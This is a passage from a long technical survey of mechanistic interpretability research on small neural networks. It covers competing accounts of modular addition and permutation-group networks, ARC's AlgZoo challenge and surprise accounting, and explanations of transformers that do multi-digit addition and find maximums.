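Later work by He et al. supports the main idea. They found the same doubled phases in their network without attention, and describe the summation as a majority vote in which evenly spread phases cancel the noise of individual neurons. For neurons that square their input, the sum at one frequency is cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos w(a+b−c), which is the Pizza formula with its extra factor squared.

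However, the waves do not have to be sines. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97, using separate input weights for a and b. Those weights were close to square waves, which jump between two values, but the output phase was still the sum of the two input phases.

### One algorithm or two?

The split between Clock and Pizza bears on universality, the hope that networks trained on the same data arrive at the same solution. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues explain that the split became influential because it suggested basic limits to interpretability. If a task this small has several solutions, finding circuits in large models could be far harder than researchers had expected.

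Members of the same group tried twice in 2025 to restore universality, reaching different conclusions about whether Clock and Pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, accepts that they are different circuits but treats both as ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write using different data structures.

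The abstract algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, its remainder modulo 91 must be 10. A prime such as 113 cannot be factored like this, but the frequencies play a similar role. Each frequency's dial narrows the answer down to a set of near neighbours, and only the right answer is close on every dial. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, frequency 35 ruled out the closest rival at frequency 14.

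McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments agreed. They examined networks with one to four layers under many training settings, and in most cases they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without losing accuracy. But the abstract algorithm leaves the details of the computation open, so two researchers could agree on it and still disagree about what a given neuron does. They also could not explain why networks with trainable embeddings end up using only a few frequencies, when simpler networks with one hidden layer use all of them.

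*On the geometry and topology of representations*, from December 2025, goes further and denies that there are two algorithms. Its main evidence comes from the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The team examined the inputs to the neurons at one frequency for every pair of a and b. In a true Clock, the attention heads would already have added the angles, so these inputs would trace the edge of a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in Pizza do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the dial, which was supposed to distinguish Pizza from Clock. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the team concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". On this account, the MLP does most of the multiplication and learned attention does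 only a little.

The paper's own measurements suggest that networks with fixed and with learned attention may still differ. When the team repeated Zhong and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of network overlapped considerably on distance irrelevance. On the test that compares responses to a and b, however, the difference between them was very strong by the paper's statistical comparison. Clock and Pizza are probably idealised descriptions that real networks match only in part. For example, Yip and colleagues' supposed Pizza network had logits closer to the Clock formula, and their supposed Clock network had the disc expected of Pizza.

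### What the corrections imply for harder targets

This history gives a reason to distrust explanations of more complicated networks. Nanda and colleagues' account had passed demanding ablation tests, but replacing a neuron with a formula for its output shows only what the neuron produces, not how it produces it. That gap was visible from the start, because Nanda and Lieberum had openly called the multiplication convoluted. Other problems took longer to surface, and the disc in the published Clock network went unreported for more than two years, although anyone could have downloaded the network and looked.

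Swaroop's experiments also show that finding the correct algorithm's waves in a network's weights does not prove that the network can add unseen pairs correctly. When 30% of the training answers were false, the networks got only 0.4% of unseen pairs right, yet their weights still contained the frequencies and phases of the correct algorithm. Replacing the weights with ideal waves built from these frequencies and phases raised the accuracy to 95.8%.

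Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that a plausible explanation may be incomplete or may not correspond to the network's internals at all. They recommend compact proofs for choosing between rival explanations, but note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. In a language model, an error like the one Yip and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed, because there would be no exact formula to compare with and no complete set of inputs to test.

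The same history can also be read as a success for the method. No correction replaced the Fourier features, and the later accounts are more compatible than the dispute over names suggests. The disc is made of Zhong and colleagues' midpoints, and the doubled phases explain how an MLP can turn them into the right answer. Researchers could find the mistakes because the claims were precise enough to test, as when a formula that should have fitted better fitted worse.

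This is good evidence that mechanistic interpretability can correct itself, but under unusually favourable conditions. Yip and colleagues could train a new network in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and every team could compare its account with the network's behaviour on all possible inputs. The convergence is also less independent than it looks, since much of the case for a single algorithm comes from one group. The ease of modular addition helped researchers discover where the first explanation was wrong at least as much as it helped them find that explanation.

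## Does the success survive when the order of operations matters?

The success partly survives. Researchers have analyzed the internals of small networks that learned non-commutative groups, but the best explanation so far guarantees high accuracy for a little under half of the networks in its main test. It took three teams to get that far, and the first two disagreed about how the same kind of network works.

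The main test case was S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. It has 14,400 input pairs, close to the 12,769 of addition modulo 113, so if a network trained on S5 is harder to explain, the number of inputs is not the reason. The task keeps nearly all the other advantages of modular addition, but it is not commutative, so simple waves are no longer enough.

### Shuffling three cards

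The order of two shuffles can change the result even with only three cards in a row, ABC. Suppose one shuffle swaps the cards in the first two places, and another swaps the cards in the last two. Doing them in that order gives BAC and then BCA. The opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. Each shuffle is a permutation, and three cards have six permutations in all. By the usual convention, for permutations a and b, ab means doing b first and then a.

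A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two permutations that leave the third card in place, doing nothing and swapping the first two cards, form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation comes last, the cosets of this subgroup sort the six permutations into three pairs by where the third card ends up. If it comes first, the cosets pair the permutations by which card ends up in third place. In a commutative group, the two sortings would be the same.

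A representation writes each permutation as a matrix, so that combining permutations becomes multiplying matrices. Suppose the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the first at the top, the second at bottom left and the third at bottom right. Every permutation is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. With a semicolon between rows, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives

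[−1, 0; 0, 1] × [0.50, −0.87; −0.87, −0.50] = [−0.50, 0.87; −0.87, −0.50]

which is a third of a turn clockwise. Multiplying the same matrices in the opposite order gives a third of a turn anticlockwise.

This representation is irreducible because no choice of axes splits all six matrices into smaller independent blocks. The group has two more irreducible representations, both with 1 × 1 matrices. One assigns 1 to every permutation, and the other, the sign representation, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

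In modular addition, the irreducible representations correspond to the dials. Frequency k turns the number a into a rotation matrix for the angle wa, whose entries are cos wa and sin wa, up to sign. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices as large as 6 × 6.

### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Fourier account to every finite group. Their main network was simpler than the earlier transformer. It had a separate embedding table for each input and a single layer of 128 neurons, but no attention. They trained it on 40% of the S5 pairs, and it grokked, as the modular addition network had.

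For a representation ρ, their proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embedding tables.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, and the trace is as large as possible. With the triangle matrices, the trace is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the other five permutations. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of this one.

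The main network relied on two of the seven representations, the sign and the standard representation, whose 4 × 4 matrices are the five-card counterpart of the triangle's. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding tables used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm does not use did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in simple networks and transformers trained on seven groups, five of them non-commutative.

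Step 2 was the weak point. The team could show exactly how neurons multiply two signs, but described the general case as challenging to interpret. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 76.7%. The original account of modular addition had a gap in the same place, so the difficulty predates the work on non-commutative groups.

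The team also could not explain why networks learned some representations more often than others. Multiplying each matrix in the standard representation of S5 by its permutation's sign gives a second representation, also with 4 × 4 matrices. Across 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often than this one.

### An algorithm that sorts permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects. Their first clue was a neuron to which each input contributed one of only six values, one for each coset of a 20-member subgroup. They then compared every neuron with every subgroup, of which S5 has 156. In over 99.2% of the neurons, the coset accounted for some of the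 variation in the contributions, and in most it accounted for almost all of it.

The simplest examples are the sign neurons. In one such neuron, an even a contributes 1 and an odd a contributes −1, while b contributes the reverse. If a and b are both even or both odd, the contributions cancel. If a is even and b is odd, the total is 2 and the neuron fires, which shows that ab is odd. If a is odd and b is even, the total is −2, which the neuron replaces with zero, so the network needs another neuron to detect this case. Every network had at least two sign neurons, but knowing the sign of ab only cuts the candidates for ab from 120 to 60.

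Neurons that pair two subgroups, one for each input, do most of the computation. One such neuron tests whether ab takes the card in fifth place to first place. For this to happen, b moves the card to some intermediate place, and a must then move it from there to first place. The table shows what each input contributes.

| Place | b contributes, if it moves the fifth card here | a contributes, if it moves the card here to first place |
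|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose b moves the fifth card to place 2. If a moves the card in place 2 to first place, the contributions cancel, and the fifth card ends up first. If a leaves the card in place 1 where it is, the total is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron fires, and the output weights lower the score of every permutation that takes the fifth card to first place, which rules those permutations out. As with the sign neurons, a negative total becomes zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to handle those cases. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

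To check that these neurons produce the networks' answers, Stander and colleagues removed all the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. They also found no matrices in the weights, except the trivial ones for the sign of the permutation, and no evidence of matrix multiplication.

They argued that the logits resemble traces because the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts matching cards would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues measured could not distinguish the two.

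### Tests that both algorithms could pass

Stander and colleagues also tested their coset account by altering the networks. For example, on this account the contributions of the two inputs have to cancel, so reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should do severe damage. Many totals also have to be close to zero, so noise that pushes them up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down. All the results fitted the account.

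In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
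|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embedding tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Make negative totals positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing ReLU(x) with |x|, which makes negative totals positive, lowered the loss on S5 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This had seemed especially telling, and Stander and colleagues counted it against the representation account, which had not predicted it. But the same change also lowered the loss on addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explained the effect with the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles every signal and makes the network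 more confident in answers it already gets right.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but this gave little reason to prefer it to other algorithms. Stander and colleagues had themselves written that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. Both explanations lacked the ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ move only onto one another. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for three cards. For four objects, Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights. For five objects, the ρ-set of the standard representation is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

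The networks combine several circuits of the following form, where c is again a candidate answer:

score(c) = − Σ (v · ρ(c)v′) × ReLU[v · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)v′]

The sum runs over all pairs of points v and v′ in the ρ-set, and each pair has at least one neuron. The dot combines two vectors into a single number, and u is a fixed direction that all the neurons in the circuit share.

The direction u assigns a number to each point, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Inside the brackets, the circuit takes the number of the point that a moves to v and subtracts the number of the point that b moves v′ to. The result is zero if the two points are the same. This is the paired-subgroup neuron again, with points in place of cards. When the neuron fires, the factor in front lowers the score of every candidate that takes v′ to v, relative to the other candidates.

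The three cards again give a small example. Let u assign 1, 0 and −1 to the three places, let b swap the first two cards and let a swap the last two, so that the right answer is BCA. The nine neurons then give each candidate the following penalty, omitting a constant shared by all six.

| Candidate | Cards in the right place | Trace score | Penalty from the ρ-set circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BCA** | 3 | **2** | **0** |
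| BAC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ABC | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| CAB | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Both methods choose BCA but score the wrong answers differently. CBA has the same trace as BAC but twice the penalty. Such differences may account for part of the 15% of the logit variance that the traces left unexplained.

The ρ-set account unifies the other two. An input's contribution to a neuron fits the ρ-set description exactly when it is both built from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. The account also explains the preference for the standard representation, whose smallest ρ-set has five points and therefore needs 25 neurons. The other 4 × 4 representation needs ten points and 100 neurons, most of the 128 available. More generally, networks favour the representations of S5 in order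 of the size of their smallest ρ-set, not the size of their matrices. The account is more convincing because the team did not design it to explain this pattern.

### How many networks does the explanation cover?

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, which researchers had also used to guarantee accuracy bounds for modular addition. In an ideal ρ-set circuit, each logit depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, just as the logits for modular addition depend only on a + b − c. This reduces 120³ (1,728,000) logits to 120 numbers, so one pair of inputs is enough to check the ideal network. The proof also bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one.

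The team trained 100 networks on S5 and could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run every pair. These times exclude the search for the points and directions in each network. That search was fragile. The team ran it several times and kept the result that gave the best bound.

The earlier explanations gave no useful bound by themselves. The representation account left the multiplication unexplained, and the proof based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The coset account could still be true, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have been too pessimistic.

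Wu and colleagues' own method also gave an accuracy bound of 0% for roughly half of the networks, although these networks answered practically every pair correctly. Many of them departed from the ρ-set account. In some, the direction u varied between neurons. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably found an inferior solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as the neurons for modular addition approximate an integral, but they do not fully understand how. At least one of these departures appeared in 45% of the networks.

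S5 was also a favourable choice of group because its ρ-sets are small for its size. The account did not fit 48% of the networks trained on S4, the group of permutations of four objects, or 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

Still, when the explanation applies, the guarantee from Wu and colleagues is in one respect stronger than the one for modular addition, because it bounds the accuracy of the whole network, while Yip and colleagues bounded the error of one step. The mathematics was harder without commutativity, but researchers could still analyze the networks.

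Knowing the mathematics helped at every stage. Both earlier teams used the Fourier transform for groups, and Wu and colleagues guessed how the output weights relate to the input weights by analogy with modular addition. But knowing it was not enough to determine which of several correct algorithms a network had learned. The two earlier teams were careful and could inspect every weight and run every input, yet they disagreed about the algorithm.

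### Predicting the features before training

By 2026 researchers could calculate, before training a network, which features it would need. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) derives a small subspace from the group's multiplication table alone. This subspace must contain all the matrix entries of the representations it uses, and those representations together must distinguish every element of the group. For modular addition, the sine and cosine of a single frequency span one such subspace. For S5, the smallest such subspaces have 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embeddings, and there are two of them, one for each 4 × 4 representation.

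Networks trained normally on S5 took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the predicted subspace, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size could not fit even the training pairs. Without any constraint, the embeddings still moved towards the predicted subspace, and the median share of their squared size inside it rose from about 13% to 90.5% during training. All twenty networks learned the standard representation. The paper does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that this representation needs fewer neurons, as Wu and colleagues calculated.

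The theory also predicts failures. A network that receives only the signs of two permutations can narrow the answer to 60 candidates, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. Jeong and colleagues computed such limits for 163 combinations of group, task and restricted embeddings, and the trained networks' accuracy was within 3% of the prediction on average.

Their tasks included conjugation, aba⁻¹, and the commutator, a⁻¹b⁻¹ab, which are interesting only if order matters. With ordinary addition, conjugation would be a + b − a, which is b, and the commutator would always be zero. Chughtai and colleagues had expected conjugation to require two layers of neurons, because it seems to involve two matrix multiplications. But *Learning words in groups* (2025) reports that networks with one hidden layer can learn and generalise arbitrary expressions of this kind. The commutator was harder in practice.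 Neither ordinary training nor any of seven published methods for speeding up grokking reached generalisation within Jeong and colleagues' step budget.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under an idealised form of training, every neuron settles on a single irreducible representation. This strengthens the view that the features come from the task. But knowing the features in advance would not have resolved the dispute over S5, because the matrix and coset algorithms can both work within the same 16 dimensions.

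Some of this mathematics extends slightly beyond groups. In multiplication modulo 15, for example, multiplying by 3 is irreversible, because 3 × 1 and 3 × 6 both leave remainder 3. But the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group in which multiplying by 6 changes nothing. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on such tasks appears to handle groups like this one separately, with Fourier features for each, and that this explains a substantial part of its logits.

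Jeong and colleagues' prediction depends on the network receiving group elements as bare symbols. When the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, a network that turns raw data into features, the subspace they calculate is no more useful than a random one of the same size. Tasks without algebraic structure have no such subspace to calculate.

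## Is a small network with a simple task enough?

A small network with a simple task can still be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a network that ARC's researchers worked on at length and could not fully explain, though it has only 432 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 227,000 in the modular addition network. But ARC's standard for an explanation is unusually strict. By more ordinary standards, researchers have explained other small networks well, even when their tasks have no group structure.

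AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families that each learn a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent most of its time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the second-largest number is 0.3, so the answer is the first position.

This task isn't built on a group, but it does have some symmetry. Doubling every number leaves the answer unchanged, and swapping two numbers changes the answer to match. But these networks read the numbers in order and process the early ones more often than the late ones, so they can't treat all positions alike.

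They are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a small internal state. Here the state consists of d neurons, all starting at zero, and each new number changes it as follows:

new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × latest number)

A is a d × d matrix of weights, B is a list of d weights, and ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last of n numbers, a third set of weights, C, turns the state into n logits, one for each position. The network has d² + d + nd parameters.

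### Ten parameters, explained

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to find the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. On random inputs from a normal distribution, it is wrong about once in 13,000 times.

ARC also built a version by hand that is never wrong, and it shows the method more clearly. Its weights are B = (1, −1), A = [−1, 1; 1, −1] and C = [1, −1; −1, 1]. Suppose x is 3 and y is 1. After the first number, the neurons hold 3 and 0, since −3 becomes zero. After the second, the first neuron gets −3 + 1 = −2, which becomes zero, and the second gets 3 − 1 = 2. The logits are then −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, which holds the smaller number. One neuron computes y − x, the other computes x − y, and any negative result becomes zero.

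The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. ARC first rescaled the neurons so that B became (1, −1), which does not affect the outputs. The signs of the weights, and whether each entry of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size, then fix the general form of the network's decision. The second logit minus the first is always

difference = a·x − b·y

where a and b are positive. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever x is larger than y, and negative whenever y is larger.

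The values of a and b depend on which neurons are active. The plane of inputs (x, y) therefore divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a and b. Four of the wedges each lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the network is always right there. The other two wedges contain the line, so a and b have to be almost equal in them. They differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from x = y. The network is wrong on inputs between the two lines, which make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate.

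ARC calls this kind of calculation a mechanistic estimate because it deduces the network's accuracy from its structure instead of inferring it from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea. Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, and an initial argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then tries a hundred strings and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to think that the untested strings behave like the tested ones.

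A mechanistic estimate can be poor, such as guessing before any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore uses a measure called surprise accounting to decide whether an estimate amounts to full understanding. Checking a fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit of surprise, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total also includes any surprise about the accuracy that remains after the explanation, which here is close to zero.

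| Step in the explanation | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which works for any network of this kind | 0 bits |
| Check the signs of ten parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 bits |
| Check which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
| Check that a and b agree to one part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

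ARC compares this total with the amount of selection that training carried out. Selecting the best half of all candidate networks counts as one bit, so 40 bits means picking one network out of about a trillion. An explanation is complete if its surprise is no greater than the amount of selection. ARC did not measure the selection directly and claims only that 40 bits is a plausible match, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal.

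The measure penalises explanations that consist of many separate checks. For example, testing the modular addition network on every pair gives its exact accuracy. But a random guess is right once in 113 times, so each correct answer adds about 6.8 bits, and the total for all 12,769 comes to about 87,000 bits. An explanation based on trigonometry should need far fewer bits.

### Where the explanation runs out

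The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even with only 32 parameters, it has too many regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine cases, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that need different amounts of computation. They believe they more or less understand this network, but they are less confident than they are about the first. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

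The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for individual neurons with a recognisable function, as others had done for modular addition, and found five that track maximums. The table shows four of them in idealised form as the network reads 1, 4, 2 and 3.

| Latest number | Neuron 2: largest before the latest | Neuron 4: how far the latest raises the maximum | Neuron 7: largest so far minus the latest | Neuron 1: as neuron 7, ignoring the third-latest |
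|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights behind this are simple. At each step, neuron 2 adds its own previous value to that of neuron 4, and the sum is the old maximum. Neuron 4 subtracts the same sum from the latest number and replaces a negative result with zero, so its value is how much the latest number raised the maximum. The fifth neuron, number 6, resembles neuron 7 but ignores the second-latest number.

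A maximum that leaves out one number helps find the second-largest. In the last row, neuron 7 shows that some earlier number exceeds 3. Neuron 1, which leaves out the 4, shows that no other number does, so the latest number, 3, must be the second-largest. ARC built a network on this principle that computes all ten such maximums and is right 99% of the time.

However, the hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so their designs can't be quite the same. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complicated.

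An explanation of this network also has to account for its mistakes. If the network used a correct method for finding the second-largest number, its accuracy would be 100%, but it is 95.3%. Nanda and colleagues did not have this problem, because their network gave almost no wrong answers.

### A stricter test than ablation

Because counting surprise is difficult, ARC usually tests whether a mechanistic estimate comes closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 random sequences take under 30 million, and they give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. For the 10-parameter network, ARC's estimate needed a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For the 32-parameter network, the two methods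 did about equally well. ARC offers the 432-parameter network as a public challenge and would regard a method that matched sampling on it as a major breakthrough. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method also has to work on average over altered copies of the network.

Nanda and colleagues used ablation tests to show what the modular addition network depended on, but they measured each altered network's loss by running it. To meet ARC's standard, they would have had to derive the loss from the weights, including the effect of the 79 neurons that their formulas did not fit well.

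Compact proofs, which use a network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy, come closer to ARC's standard, but they too would not easily beat sampling. For permutations of five objects, the proofs took about a third as long as running the network on every pair, and they often gave no useful bound. Testing the network on a random third of the pairs would have estimated an accuracy of 99.99% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the proofs, because a sample gives no guarantee.

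### What the parameter counts show

The size of the modular addition network follows from its published dimensions.

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Embeddings for 113 numbers and the equals sign | 114 × 128 = 14,592 |
| Embeddings for three positions | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| Four attention heads | 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 |
| MLP, with 640 constants added to its sums | 2 × 128 × 512 + 640 = 131,712 |
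| Output weights | 128 × 113 = 14,464 |
| **Total** | **226,688** |

The modular addition network has about 525 times as many parameters as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not explain, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Most of the modular addition network's weights repeat a few patterns at five frequencies. The extra neurons may have helped the researchers. Most of the 512 neurons could specialise in a single frequency, whereas the AlgZoo network's 16 neurons have to keep track of ten numbers and probably need to share the work.

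The comparison doesn't prove that the AlgZoo network is difficult because it lacks group structure. The network also takes real numbers as inputs, so nobody can test it on every one, and it applies the same weights ten times in a row. It was trained with only a small amount of weight decay. ARC mentions modular addition as earlier work aimed at full understanding but does not report a surprise count for it, so the modular addition network might fail ARC's test as well.

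A short rule behind the training data also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned a short rule. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a challenge to recover a hidden labelling rule from a small transformer. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, worked out how the transformer labelled its inputs but did not find the rule, which they argued the transformer had never learned. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification.

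### Readers try the 432-parameter network

Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals feeding them depend almost entirely on three quantities: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula in these quantities explained 99.2% of the variance, but closer to 95% for some subsets of the data. This reader had not examined the other neurons and did not know how the network stores the position of the second-largest number.

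The other reader, Martin Keane, took up that question. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the smaller numbers seem to cause the mistakes. Removing almost any neuron severely damaged the network. Keane found that the network's state moves along a spiral as it reads the sequence, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. This use of an angle resembles the dials of modular addition, although nothing in this task's algebra requires an angle.

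Another participant asked whether Keane could use the account to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications, which standard methods can analyse. Three directions in the state explained 94 to 98% of the variance in the logits when the largest number came first, and one direction explained 87 to 93% when it came second. This is progress in understanding how the network works, but it does not yet predict the network's accuracy.

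### Long addition with carries

Under less demanding standards, researchers have explained useful parts of small networks without a single neat formula. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The network saw fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible questions during training. It has to write its answer starting with the highest digit, whereas people usually start with the units and carry to the left.

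According to Quirke and Barez, the network handles each digit of the answer separately. For the thousands digit, one attention head adds the two thousands digits modulo 10. A second head checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. A third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP then combines these results, which have 10, 3 and 2 possible values, giving 60 cases. So the task contains small modular additions linked by carries.

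This account implies a weakness, because the network looks only two columns to the right of the digit it is computing. In 445 + 555, the units carry into the tens, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9 and pass the carry on, so the thousands digit should be 1. But the procedure doesn't check the units for that digit, and the tens digits alone, 4 and 5, produce no carry. Following the procedure exactly therefore gives 0 instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would struggle with such questions, and then found a high loss on them. One table in the paper fits this poorly, since it lists a very low final loss for the broader class of questions in which a column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry. Quirke and Barez caution that the table's figures are not very informative.

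The description allows a rough estimate of the error rate. In random questions, two digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases and produce a carry in 45%. The thousands digit should therefore be wrong in 0.45% of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45). Quirke and Barez did not make this estimate, but it is the kind of prediction ARC wants from an explanation.

Ablation supports the division of labour between the heads. Replacing the output of the head that adds the digits with its average raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. But Quirke and Barez did not test their claim that the MLP stores the 60 cases as a lookup table, and they did not work out how the network computes the first two digits of the answer.

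### Errors without a pattern

Gross and colleagues came closer to ARC's standard with networks that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers on this task, each with a single attention head and no MLP. Based on the published dimensions, each network has 8,320 parameters, about 19 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not explain. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

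The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order in the sequence, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, so if the sequence contains 40 and 37, the 40 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as the 37.

Gross and colleagues then tested how much of the network's accuracy this explanation let them guarantee. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies.

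| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
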